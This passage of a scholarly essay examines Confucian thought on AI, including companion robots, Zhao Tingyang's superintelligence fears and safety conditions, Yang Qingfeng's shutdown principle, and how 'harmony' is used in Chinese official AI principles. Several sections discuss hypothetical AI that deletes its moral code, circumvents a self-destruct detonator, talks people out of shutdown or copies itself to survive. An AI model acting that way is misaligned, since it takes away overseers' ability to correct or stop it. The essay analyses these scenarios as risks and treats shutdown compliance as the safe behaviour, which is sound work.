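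Bell takes much the same view of AI teachers. He writes that Confucians prefer one-to-one teaching, in which the teacher earns the student's trust and sets a good example, and the two might eat, drink and sing together after class. An AI teacher is a second choice for places where no human teacher is available. The worry is also somewhat relevant to human control, because people who have stopped learning for themselves would be poor judges of what an advanced AI was doing.

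Confucian scholars have disagreed most openly over companion robots, including sex robots. Fang Xudong defended such robots on Confucian grounds in a 2024 article, and Qiu and Cheng (2025) reject his argument in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?* According to Qiu and Cheng, Fang argues that a programmer can give a robot the traditional virtues of a wife, which he takes to be gentleness, obedience and loyalty. Because the robot is an object, he argues, its obedience oppresses no woman, so Confucians can keep the ideal without the injustice that modern critics see in it.

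Wang Pei replies that Fang has kept the submission but discarded the human relationship that gave it meaning. Chen Ming objects that a wife's virtue is closely tied to having children and continuing the family, which a robot cannot do. Qiu and Cheng add that the early Confucians put respect at the centre of marriage, and that Fang attributes to them a doctrine of submission that came later. They also think the user deceives himself, because he has to believe that the robot understands him in order to feel loved, while remembering that it is a program so that he owes it nothing. This is close to the opposite of the sincerity that Confucian self-cultivation requires.

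Fang's critics seem to interpret the tradition more accurately. But for the harmony explanation, it matters more that Fang himself doesn't treat the robot as a partner and finds it acceptable because it is an object that obeys.

In *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, Wang Zhenhui argues that chatbots that imitate dead relatives can give mourners a proper way to express grief and respect. But he warns that mourners may come to depend on them, and that treating a chatbot as a substitute for the dead person is disrespectful. He therefore wants families to use these chatbots only as part of funeral and sacrificial rites, much as the *Analects* accepts harmony only when ritual regulates it.

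### Zhao Tingyang's argument against superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a contributor to the Berggruen volume, does fear catastrophe. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced a long essay by Zhao to English-language readers. The title compares him to Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI catastrophe a subject of serious discussion. Zhao's essay covers four near-term worries: unemployment, AI weapons, people's alienation from one another, and a paradox about self-driving cars. It treats superintelligence separately, as a long-term risk to human existence.

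Zhao thinks AI would become dangerous only if it gained self-awareness and free will, because a being that can reflect on its own rules can decide to change them. Great ability alone does not frighten him, since every machine surpasses people at the job it does and a Go program that no human can beat threatens nobody.

He argues that more ability does not automatically bring self-awareness. He distinguishes a technological upgrade, which makes something better at what it already does, from an existential upgrade, which turns it into a higher kind of being. Viruses, fish and reptiles have evolved to near perfection without an existential upgrade. AI would probably not undergo one either unless scientists built the capacity for it.

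Zhao calls AI and gene editing "ontological revolutions", meaning that they would change what kinds of beings exist and what it is to be human, whereas earlier inventions changed only what humans could do. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhou reports the term "de-existence" for the possibility that AI's existence puts humanity's at risk.

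Zhao blames people's willingness to start such a revolution on the modern picture of human beings as individuals who make themselves and owe nothing to history, society or nature. People who see themselves this way have no reason to stop at the limits they were born with. They also find it hard to agree on restraint, because each of them reasons about their own benefit, and individually reasonable choices can be disastrous for everyone. Zhao compares the situation to the biblical creation story. God could safely give human beings free will, even though he could then no longer control them, because he remained infinitely more powerful. Humans, by contrast, are considering giving free will to something stronger than themselves.

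Zhao, one of the Chinese philosophers who took part in the Berggruen project, has three objections to giving AI good values as a safeguard. First, people's values conflict, so an AI that learned one set would oppose everyone who held another. Second, an AI with emotions and values of its own would probably make human conflicts worse. Third, a self-aware superintelligence would have no reason to keep a moral code that served only humans, so it would most likely delete it as if it were a virus. Zhao also bluntly rejects the idea of AI as a partner. He calls the hope that humanlike AI could live with people as a new member of humanity a "fairytale view", comparable to the cute talking animals in cartoons.

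If superintelligence arrives anyway, Zhao hopes it will have no desires, emotions or values. He likens this state to Buddha-nature and recalls the Monkey King, the rebellious immortal in the novel *Journey to the West*. The gods still thought him dangerous after they imprisoned him under a mountain, and he stopped being a threat only when he became a Buddha. This part of the argument is not very coherent. An AI that deletes its moral code to be free must already want freedom, and one that wanted nothing would have no reason to delete the code or to do anything useful.

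Zhao's emphasis on self-awareness is also doubtful. A system could pursue a goal, and resist people who got in its way, without being self-aware in any interesting sense. Some of his examples of what machines cannot do are now outdated. He predicted that a machine asked for the last digit of pi would calculate forever, but today's chatbots reply that there isn't one. Someone who relied on his test would feel safe until a machine became self-aware, which nobody knows how to detect.

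One of Zhao's points holds despite these problems. He argues that even a kind superintelligence would be a ruler, and that people who had lost the power to decide their own future would live on but be "spiritually bereft". For Zhao, losing control is a catastrophe in itself, even if the AI looks after everyone well.

Zhao sets out four conditions for safety, the later ones stricter because the earlier ones may fail. First, humans and AI would need almost unlimited energy, for instance from fusion, so that they did not compete for it. Second, the AI would need a built-in device that destroyed it if it tried to alter its own programming or the device itself. Zhao calls this the "Gödelian Program Detonator", after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Zhao hopes the AI would have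 a similar blind spot about the detonator, but admits that this is a philosopher's fancy. His third condition is to plan for the device's failure, since the AI might find a way around it, or might go mad and set it off on purpose once people depended on the AI for survival. His fourth is a ban on all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself, which he considers the only sure protection.

A ban needs someone to enforce it everywhere, so Zhao ends with the world order he has long argued for, which he calls *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven". The whole world would be a single political unit, and its members would put avoiding harm to one another ahead of maximizing their own gains. A change would count as an improvement only if everyone were better off, whereas the usual standard in economics, Pareto improvement, requires only that somebody gains and nobody loses. But the states competing to develop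 AI are the ones that would have to create this order. Zhao does not claim that they are about to do so, and he thinks wars over life extension and enhanced intelligence may destroy humanity before any superintelligence could.

### How much of the argument is Confucian

Two of Zhao's premises come from the classical tradition, and both make him more worried. The first is that a person is defined by relationships with others. On his reading of Confucius, a human organism is fully human if and only if it recognizes other people as human. If AI provided everything people used to get from each other, people would become, in Zhao's words, "redundant to one another". By his definition they would then lose part of their humanity, even if nobody died. This danger would grow as AI became a better companion.

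The other premise is *shengsheng* (生生), the continual renewal of life, which Zhao takes from the *I Ching*. He distinguishes reasoning aimed at truth, and therefore at what is technically possible, from reasoning aimed at survival. The inventions celebrated in the *I Ching*, such as fishing nets, farm tools and boats, helped people secure a future. Zhao concludes that no invention may come to negate life, and that people should not develop any technology capable of destroying the species or civilization.

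Song also draws on the *I Ching*, but finds in it a reason to accept change calmly. The book supports both readings, since it is about change and about life continuing through change, but Zhao's is more relevant to extinction.

The rest of the argument is not especially Confucian, and harmony has very little part in it. Zhao's account of free will, his use of Gödel and his claim that individual reason leads to collective folly could all come from a Western philosopher, and his images of a harmless superintelligence are Buddhist and Daoist. Someone who had never heard of Confucius could easily accept that people should not build a ruler they cannot control. The classical premises make the argument stricter. For Zhao, survival is a limit on what people may do, and no expected benefit can outweigh it.

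### Yang Qingfeng's compact with superintelligence

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, began publishing on superintelligence after large language models made it a more practical subject. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he argues in his book on the risks that the greatest threat is "not malevolence but autonomous logic". A superintelligence that carried out human goals without limit could cause a "civilizational reset" even if it shared its makers' values. This improves on Zhao's account because the AI doesn't have to become self-aware or rebel first.

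Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviews several ways to reduce the risk and finds problems with most of them. Aligning a superintelligence requires weaker minds to prevail over a stronger one, which he calls a paradox. Developers could weaken a model through distillation, a way of transferring what a model has learned, or make it deteriorate by feeding it synthetic data, though using synthetic data this way is controversial. Yang also considers a "Gödel bomb", a thought experiment that appears to be Zhao's detonator and that its proposer has since abandoned.

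Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat human beings as ends, a term that comes from Kant rather than Confucius. If people order it to shut down, it should do so of its own accord, without trying to persuade them to withdraw the order or copying itself to survive. This describes quite well how a safe superintelligence would behave, but it does not explain how to build one. Developers who could make a system reliably act on such a principle would already have solved most of the alignment problem. The proposal also leaves open Zhao's question of why the system would keep the principle.

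The book adds Yang's "ethical intelligent compact", a contract for symbiosis that benefits both humans and superintelligence. He says the two should be neither master and servant nor adversaries. This is hard to combine with the shutdown rule, since a party that must end its own existence when the other tells it to is hardly an equal. A contract also protects the weaker side, which here would be humanity, only if somebody can enforce it.

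Confucian ethics has a model that might serve Yang better than a contract. Confucius advises children who think their parents are wrong to object gently, and to remain respectful and obedient if the parents won't listen (*Analects* 4.18). An AI could similarly object to a shutdown and then comply. Even this may allow too much, because a superintelligence could be persuasive enough to talk people out of the shutdown with one gentle objection. Yang presumably rules out persuasion for that reason.

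Like Zeng, Yang hopes for symbiosis and takes catastrophe seriously. The book recommends Chinese ideas such as the unity of humanity and nature, and its ideal AI is named after *fenggu* ("wind and bone"), a classical term of praise for vigorous, firm writing. In his recommendation for the book, Zhao warns that "all response strategies have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective," and says he hopes humanity will have enough time.

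### Machines in a subordinate role

Most of the classical relations are between unequals who owe each other different things, so a Confucian who wants humans to remain in charge can use them as a model. In an early version of the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's Confucian code of ethics for robots, a robot's first duty is to fulfil its assigned role. Di Toro quotes a later rule that a robot must help human beings "in their pursuit of moral improvement". Liu rejects robots that maximize benefit to society without regard to justice, kindness or personal relationships. She proposes that programmers set up an environment in which a robot learns to act acceptably, with humans involved in its decisions.

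Liu's robot would serve its owner loyally and also help the owner improve. That combination could be awkward, because the robot needs some view of what improvement is, and the owner may not share it.

Di Toro uses a line from the *Analects* (2.12), "The noble man is not a tool," to raise a deeper problem. A robot with real virtue would not be a tool, so keeping it in permanent service would be hard to justify. People could use a robot without virtue with a clear conscience, but it would make a poor moral example. Liu's scheme seems to need a robot good enough to guide people but not good enough to deserve better treatment. Di Toro also doubts that a machine can have virtue without a body, because Chinese thought does not separate thinking and feeling from each other or from the body.

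Bell and Bella Pei Wang choose one side of this dilemma. The title of the fifth chapter of their book *Just Hierarchy* (2020) calls for a master–slave relation between humans and machines. Bell's essay on Confucian communism draws on that chapter and adds a Marxist reason. In Marx's ideal of higher communism, advanced machinery does the socially necessary labour and leaves people free for creative work. Neither Bell's Confucians nor his Communists want machines to take part in decisions, though the Confucians want the free time for their families and the Communists want it for painting and composing.

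This hierarchy is a norm for how humans and machines should relate, and it doesn't ensure that the machines will obey. Masters have also had good reason to fear the people they enslaved, so someone who accepts the hierarchy might be more anxious about advanced AI than someone who expects friendship with it.

Chenyang Li is relaxed about humans losing their special status, but even he finds a case for control in the Confucian tradition. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, held that human nature is bad and that only education and strict rules make people good. Li suggests that an ethics for AI on Xunzi's model would consist mainly of "devising effective rules". He would combine this with Mencius's more hopeful view and give AI something like a kind heart, above all in systems that care for people. Whether a Confucian prefers rules or kindness for AI may depend on whether they find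 Xunzi or Mencius more convincing about human nature.

In *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang appeal to harmony itself to justify limits. They argue that scientists should not do everything that is technically possible, and they draw on traditional principles such as governing technique by the Way (以道驭术) and putting people first. They want assessments before development begins, adjustable controls and periodic reviews so that human society develops harmoniously.

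### Whether one tradition can explain both calm and alarm

Some scholars dispute the reading of the classics on which the harmony explanation depends. In *Are AI Robots Human?*, Loi (2026) examines how the early Confucians named and classified things, and concludes that Mencius and Xunzi put human beings at the centre from the outset. This conflicts with Song's non-anthropocentric reading. Both could be partly right, since a thinker can regard humans as part of nature and still classify everything else by its use to them. But if Loi is right, non-anthropocentrism is weak support for the claim that Confucianism in particular makes people calm about AI.

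The Daoist evidence has a similar problem. Big Think points out that early practitioners of the schools Song draws on "often rebuked machines". In the best-known example, from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a disciple of Confucius sees an old gardener carrying water from a well in a jar and recommends a simple lever to do the job faster. The gardener knows about the lever but would be ashamed to use it. He says that where there are machines, there are machine worries, and then machine hearts. Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* traces the unease to the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), when stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds provoked worries about destruction beyond human control.

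A defender can reply that these are all philosophers, while the harmony explanation is about habits of thought that ordinary people pick up without reading philosophy. That is fair in Zhao's case, since his detonator has surely not influenced public opinion much. But most of the evidence for the explanation also comes from philosophers' writing, so anyone who sets Zhao aside as unrepresentative has to set aside Song's calmer colleagues and Zhang Zai too.

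If popular habits are what matter, duty to parents is more likely to shape Chinese views of AI than the triad of heaven, earth and humanity. Far more people in China grow up being told to look after their parents than being told about humanity's place in the cosmos. Popular Confucianism might therefore make people wary of AI at home, as it does the scholars. The little evidence available points the other way for a sizeable minority. Qiu and Cheng cite a study in which 35.3% of Chinese women aged 18 to 29 preferred companion robots for non-sexual emotional bonds, compared with 33.3% of men. The scholars' objections may therefore have little influence on the young, and if so, it is hard to be confident that their reassurances have more.

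Qiu and Cheng concede that the Confucian tradition could be used either to defend or to reject companion robots. The same seems to be true of superintelligence. The tradition could still influence what people believe. Christians in nineteenth-century America quoted the Bible both for and against slavery, and churches still affected their members' beliefs because a given congregation mostly heard one side. But to explain why a particular town supported abolition, one would want to know what its ministers preached, not only that its people were Christians.

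Defenders of the harmony explanation likewise have to identify which Confucian ideas reach people in China, and show that the comforting ones reach more people, or affect them more, than the alarming ones. Suppose that contact with Confucian ideas made 20% of people less afraid of AI catastrophe and 15% of people more afraid. The tradition would have influenced 35% of the population, but the calmer group would be only five percentage points larger, a difference that a survey could easily miss.

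Among the philosophers, at least, how alarmed they are depends a good deal on what they expect AI to become. Zhao is frightened only when he supposes that a self-aware AI might arrive. If he shared the forecast of Song's sceptics, who doubt that AI will ever surpass humans, he would lose most of his fear of AI catastrophe without changing his Confucian premises.

How the tradition influences the public depends largely on who passes it on. Few people read Zhang Zai on companions or the *I Ching* on *shengsheng* in the original. They know the passages that teachers, journalists and officials choose to quote, and someone who wanted the public to welcome AI would quote Zhang Zai's line about companions.

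## What "harmony" means in the Beijing AI Principles and other official texts

Chinese officials and state research institutes have used the word "harmony" in several documents about AI, with different meanings. In the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, the best known of these documents abroad, it mostly concerns cooperation among people. People sometimes incorrectly cite the Principles as putting harmony between humans and machines first.

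Yi Zeng led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. They were released on 25 May 2019 by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that the science ministry and the Beijing city government had helped set up six months earlier. The English text lists Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an alliance of AI companies among the endorsers on the day of release. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the alliance's members. Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. The principles are presented as an initiative and are not binding.

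### The clause on harmony and cooperation

The word "harmony" appears only once in the English text of the Beijing AI Principles, in the title of the twelfth principle, "Harmony and Cooperation". That principle calls for a system of AI governance that crosses disciplines, sectors, organizations and regions, in order to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governing AI, and "jointly cope with the impact of AI" in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis".

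In this principle, organizations and regions cooperate with one another to cope with the impact of AI, and AI itself is not a partner. The other principles are much the same. AI should serve humanity and conform to human values, and developers should keep making systems more robust and controllable. The last principle encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which was unusual for a document of this kind in 2019. The principle on employment comes closest to describing a partnership, since it encourages "Human-AI coordination" and new forms of work that use human strengths.

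The Chinese wording doesn't change this. The clause is titled 和谐与合作 (*hexie yu hezuo*), and *hezuo* literally means working together. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp made notes from the Chinese version soon after its release. He or she found no significant difference from the English apart from some mistranslations, and took the clause to mean cooperation between fields and organizations. These notes are thin evidence, but they agree with the plain meaning of the clause's title.

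### Two uses of "optimizing symbiosis"

The phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" could be read as treating AI as a partner to humans, because it appears in quotation marks without a definition. In biology, symbiosis means different organisms living together, so a reader could easily think of humans and AI. At the launch, however, Zeng explained the idea as a relation among people, telling Xinhua that he looked forward to cooperation between organizations, institutions and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis".

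Zeng had already written about harmony with AI itself. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (December 2018), Zeng, Lu and Huangfu compared 27 sets of AI principles from around the world, including the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles from Zeng's own group. They recommended that universities and companies take safety more seriously, and that drafters plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 sets ignored. They also recommended that drafters move from "human-centered" principles to "harmonious" ones that consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

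Five months later, the Beijing principles followed the first two recommendations, with one principle on controlling risks and another on long-term planning. The third is hard to find in the principles, which are more conventional than what Zeng had recommended. They still describe AI as serving humanity and never as living. Zeng may have held the idea back because universities and companies had to endorse the text, or he may have thought it belonged to a later stage.

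By late 2020 Zeng was using the phrase for both relations. One slide title in his *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* refers to global coordination "Towards Optimizing Symbiosis for Human-AI Society". Another slide traces the idea of harmony between humans and AI to the classical idiom 和衷共济 (*hezhong gongji*), roughly "to pull together in the same boat". Zeng credits the idiom to the *Book of Documents*, where the passage is about cooperation in government between a ruler and his ministers.

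The same slides include a chart of visions for AI, from human-centred ones to ones centred on ecology or the cosmos. Zeng puts the Beijing principles and the national committee's principles under "AI for Sustainable Development" and lists "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" separately. Zeng was the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, and he apparently did not regard them as a leading example of harmonious AI.

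Zeng connects the two uses in an essay that appeared in shortened form in the *Guangming Daily*, a party newspaper, in January 2021. He argues that AI is not a zero-sum game and complains of attempts to isolate some countries from the others. Most of the essay concerns relations between states, but he adds that a shared understanding of harmony across cultures is likely to inspire "harmonious coexistence between human beings and AI in the future". Two years later he went much further in the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, under which AGI and superintelligence would take part in writing the laws of a symbiotic society.

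Both readings of the 2019 clause therefore have some support. The wording and Zeng's remarks at the launch suggest that it means cooperation among people. His earlier and later work makes it quite likely that he also meant cooperation between humans and AI. But the endorsers' understanding of the document matters too, and there is no sign that Tencent or Peking University thought they were agreeing to a future partnership with superintelligence.

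### The national principles and human-machine harmony

About three weeks later, on 17 June 2019, a national expert committee issued an official text that does apply harmony to machines, a set of eight principles. The government had created the committee that February, according to *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019). In its Chinese announcement, reprinted as *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2024), the committee says that it collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties while drafting the principles.

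DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, translates the first principle as "Harmony and friendliness" (*Translation*, 2019). The committee wants AI to increase the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values, "promote human-machine harmony" and serve the progress of civilization. It also wants developers to safeguard society's security and prevent abuse. Harmony here doesn't simply mean international cooperation, which has its own principle, the seventh.

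The Chinese phrase for human-machine harmony is 人机和谐 (*renji hexie*). *Renji* is also the everyday technical term in "human–computer interaction", so the phrase can refer to good interfaces as well as to two kinds of being living together, which is what a reader of Zeng may picture. Chinese computer scientists have held conferences on "harmonious human-machine environments" since the 2000s, largely about interfaces that people find natural to use. The committee did not explain which sense it meant, and the interface sense fits the clause well.

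The clause also requires AI to conform to human values without requiring humans to adjust to AI. In Chenyang Li's account of Confucian harmony, both parties adapt to each other, so the committee's version is closer to making a tool suit its user. The fifth principle requires AI to be controllable, and under the eighth, researchers should continue to anticipate risks from increasingly advanced AI.

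People easily confuse the two documents. You On AI's *The Beijing AI Principles*, an online reference entry, gives the date and publisher of the Beijing text but lists the eight national principles as its contents. It then credits the document with making Confucian harmony a "first-order AI ethics value". Harmony comes first among the eight national principles but twelfth among the fifteen in the Beijing text. Combining the two mistakenly suggests that a Confucian scientist wrote a manifesto putting human-machine harmony above everything else.

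### Harmony in later rules

The national committee followed its principles with the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence in September 2021. The science ministry published the Chinese text in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). None of the six basic requirements has harmony in its title. *Hexie* appears in Article 1, where the committee aims to promote "fairness, justice, harmony and security", and, according to Di Toro, under the first requirement, as "human–computer harmony and friendliness". *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the committee specified neither enforcement nor punishments.

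Di Toro interprets these phrases and the committee's call for "self-reflection and self-discipline" as references to Confucian thought. She cites the saying in the *Analects* that the noble man harmonizes without conforming. The saying shows that human–computer harmony is consistent with Confucian teaching, as she puts it, but not that the committee took the idea from Confucianism. *Hexie* had already been a common political word for well over a decade.

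The Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), China's 2023 proposal to other governments, repeats the national principles' clause on harmony nearly word for word in places. Both texts say AI should aim at the common well-being of humanity, on the premise of safeguarding the security of society and respecting people's rights and interests, and contribute to the progress of civilization. But in the initiative, as published by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the sentence begins with "people-centred" (以人为本) and omits "human-machine harmony".

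The first of these texts with much legal force is a set of trial measures on AI ethics reviews, which ten government departments issued in spring 2026. The measures require universities, companies and hospitals that work on AI to set up ethics committees, which can reject or suspend projects. *清风物语* (2026), a staff newsletter from the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the Chinese text. *Hexie* appears once, in the list of aims in Article 1, and translators disagree about its grammar. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) makes harmony a separate aim, alongside fairness and justice. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the draft, has "fair, just, harmonious, safe, and responsible innovation", so harmony describes how companies should innovate.

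A project can pass the review without anyone considering whether it promotes harmony between humans and machines. Article 3 lists seven ethical principles and Article 15 lists six subjects for reviewers to examine, and neither list includes harmony. Reviewers have to ask whether users can control a system and intervene in it, whether it can cope with extreme situations, and whether its developers have an emergency plan. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) likewise reports that reviews should focus on human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness.

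In May 2026 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications. None of the nine principles has harmony in its name, according to *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) by SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards. The seventh includes the words "Control Remains with Humans". *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) lists Tsinghua, Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek among the drafters. Tsinghua had also endorsed the Beijing principles. The guidelines advise users to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and not to let it replace real relationships.

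These guidelines also weaken a contrast that Di Toro draws between China and Europe. She notes that European guidelines from 2019 refer to the "primacy" of the human being, whereas a Chinese position paper from 2022 is people-centred but does not mention primacy. The 2026 summary lists a "challenge to human dominance" first among the ethical concerns. The Chinese drafters in this case were at least as attached to human primacy as the Europeans.

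| Document | Place of *hexie* | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Title of the twelfth of 15 principles | Cooperation in governing AI |
| National governance principles, June 2019 | Title and text of the first of eight principles | Humans and machines |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | Article 1 and the first of six requirements | A general aim, and humans and computers |
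| Ethics review measures, March 2026 | Article 1 | A general aim, or a quality of innovation |
| Ethics and safety guidelines, May 2026 | None of the nine principles' names | – |

Harmony became less prominent as the rules became more practical. One likely reason is that an ethics committee would struggle to check a system for harmony, unlike the presence of an off switch. Political fashion may matter too, since Di Toro observes that Xi Jinping uses the word less than his predecessor did.

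State media still use the word "harmony". *Rules sought for AI-human coexistence* (Zou, 2025) reports that experts at the Beijing Forum called for "civilizational harmony and shared prosperity" and for rules on how humanity and AI should coexist. The harmony here is between civilizations, and the demand concerning AI is for rules, though a hurried reader could easily take the sentence as a call for harmony with AI.

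### The case for official framing

Sceptics of the harmony explanation can argue that the wording of these texts was chosen to fit the vocabulary and aims of the party-state. The political history of *hexie* lends this argument considerable support. Hu Jintao, China's leader from 2002 to 2012, adopted the "harmonious society" (*hexie shehui*) as a central slogan in 2004, when inequality and local protests were growing. The programme promised a fairer society along with stability and order. In a 2005 speech, Hu quoted Confucius on the value of harmony.

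Official texts kept using the word "harmony" after Hu's slogan faded. In 2012 the Communist Party included harmony among its twelve "core socialist values", together with justice and friendliness. In 2018 the legislature added "harmonious" to the constitution's preamble, in its description of the modern socialist country China is to become. An expert who wrote "harmony and friendliness" at the top of a government document in 2019 was therefore using two of the politically safest words available, and could have done so without holding any view about Confucius or AI.

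Many Chinese people also know the word from a joke about censorship. When censors delete a post, internet users say they have "harmonized" it, and some write "river crab" instead, which sounds almost the same as *hexie* in Mandarin. In Yan Ying's terms, deleting objections produces sameness rather than harmony. Readers who associate the official word with censorship may not find it very comforting in a document about AI.

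The preamble to the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* calls for AI to support "the construction of a community of common destiny", another political formula, which Xi uses for the international order he favours. The same phrase appears in the preamble to the national principles and in the 2023 initiative, and Zeng ends his 2021 essay with the official English variant, "a human community with a shared future". Its regular appearance suggests that authors include it routinely.

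The endorsers were not independent of the state either. Tsinghua and Peking University are public universities, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body. A vice-minister of science and a vice-mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening of BAAI's conference in October 2019. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reports that the vice-minister, Li Meng, cited the national principles as showing China's basic attitude towards developing responsible AI.

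That position was partly meant for an audience abroad. Zeng told Xinhua that the Beijing principles reflected a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". The clause against a malicious race also suited Chinese interests. Nine days before the release, the United States had restricted American sales to Huawei, and Chinese laboratories had good reason to want cooperation to continue. The drafters had presumably begun work before then, so the clause was probably not a response to the restrictions.

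The English version of the national principles is more direct evidence of writing for foreigners. In the Chinese preamble, the committee wants AI to promote economic, social and ecological sustainable development. The English text on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) instead refers to support for "the UN sustainable development goals". The first principle is titled "Harmony and Human-friendly" in English, although the Chinese title (和谐友好) does not mention humans. The English also has "human rights" for 人类权益, which is closer to "the rights and interests of humanity". DigiChina's translation uses "human rights" too, so that change may be an ordinary translator's decision, but the reference to the UN is harder to explain that way.

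Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi, who study the ethics of AI, offer the fullest political reading of "harmony". They compared American and Chinese government policy and concluded that China is trying to balance innovation with social stability, and that "harmony" refers to this balance. They cite the security language in the national principles and draft rules from 2021 that would bar recommendation algorithms from upsetting social order. They also think that a national code of ethics lets the party decide what counts as human well-being, and they see a contradiction between the stated goal of serving humanity and the use of AI to profile and detain Uyghurs.

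Their account of the government's wider aims is persuasive, but their reading of "harmony" is less so. When they explain "harmony and friendliness", they quote the half of the clause about security and misuse but omit the half about human-machine harmony. They also infer that harmony requires people to agree in what they say, because the character 谐 contains the components for "speech" and "all". But the component for "all" is there mainly to indicate the sound, and the parts of a character are a poor guide to what an official meant by it in 2019.

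### Replies to the official-framing argument

Zeng seems to have meant what he wrote about harmony, whatever other aims he had, and his own writing is the best evidence of this. He was recommending "harmonious" principles before either 2019 document existed, and he kept developing the idea for years afterwards in ways that no slogan required. He even proposed that superintelligence help write the laws, which he didn't need to do to please the science ministry, whose more recent rules firmly favour human control.

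The reply has limits, because Zeng had close ties to the state throughout. The science ministry funded the December 2018 paper, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. He contributed to the national principles and to the 2021 norms, and a conference biography, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), still lists him as a member of the national committee. He could therefore also have influenced the government, perhaps by helping to put "human-machine harmony" into the national principles. But the phrase was familiar enough that another committee member could have suggested it.

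Some academics also support the idea. In a Chinese journal's special issue on the ethics of AI, Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes replacing "value alignment", the aim of making AI share human values, with "value symbiosis", whose two core principles are mutual benefit and mutual recognition. This would be a substantive change, because mutual recognition would give AI a standing that alignment does not.

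Another article in the same issue, by Yang Jin and Du Yanyong, examines "ethics washing", the use of ethical language for show. It distinguishes hypocrisy in the motive from falseness in the result, which the official-framing argument tends to conflate. A cynical drafter could write a rule that protects people, and a drafter who sincerely believes in harmony could write a text that changes nothing. In the 2026 measures, the word *hexie* seems to change very little.

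Official wording can be sincere even when it serves the speaker's interests. American politicians use "freedom" to win votes and justify wars, and many of them also believe in it. But self-interest is a reason to look for other evidence of belief, and there is plenty for Zeng but very little for most of the other people behind these documents. The committee did not publish its members' reasons, and a company that endorsed fifteen principles at once may not have thought hard about the one on harmony.

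The official-framing argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that "harmony" in a government document expresses a Confucian view of machines. It does not show that nobody in China holds such a view, and some people there clearly do.

### What such texts can show about the public

Neither side of this dispute shows much about public opinion. Official texts are good evidence of what institutions were willing to sign, which words were respectable and what regulators wanted developers to do. But they make recommendations rather than report what anyone expects, and probably few members of the public have read them.

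Anyone who nevertheless treats the documents as evidence of Chinese attitudes has to consider all of their contents. If the word "harmony" in the Beijing principles shows that people in China are relaxed about AI, the principles on controlling risks and on superintelligence should show that they are worried. In the rules since then, human control has become more prominent and harmony less so, and official statements about AI escaping human control have become more common since 2023. Yet Chinese respondents in the Ipsos polls became more optimistic about AI products between 2022 and 2025. A handful of documents and a few polls are limited evidence, but the documents' emphasis and public opinion have not obviously changed in the same direction.

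A better argument for inferring public attitudes from official language is that leaders seem to expect Confucian words to appeal to people. Bell writes that the political system "increasingly seeks values-based legitimacy" from the Confucian tradition, and leaders would hardly bother if the words meant nothing to the public. But leaders can misjudge their audience, as the river crab jokes suggest. Language that appeals to people in discussions of social order or foreign policy also may not appeal to them in discussions of machines, let alone make them less afraid of extinction.

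Official language could also change public attitudes, whether or not it reflects existing ones. Article 7 of the 2026 measures says the authorities are supposed to guide the mass media in educating the public about AI ethics. People could therefore get a reassuring view of AI from the news without having heard of the Beijing principles.

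## Layoffs, state promotion and censorship as other explanations

*Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, suggests that people in China are optimistic because they find AI useful in daily life, the law now protects them better, and they are used to rapid social change. It doesn't mention Confucius or harmony, although an explanation based on ancient wisdom would have flattered China.

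There is a good case that events since the late 1970s are enough to explain Chinese views on AI. Many people in China have seen technology improve their lives within a single generation. In the 1990s they also saw workers who couldn't adapt to a changing economy lose their jobs. Today they hear a lot about AI's benefits and little from organized opponents. Someone with that experience would probably tell a pollster that AI does more good than harm, whether or not Confucian ethics influenced them.

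### The layoffs of the 1990s and the "last bus"

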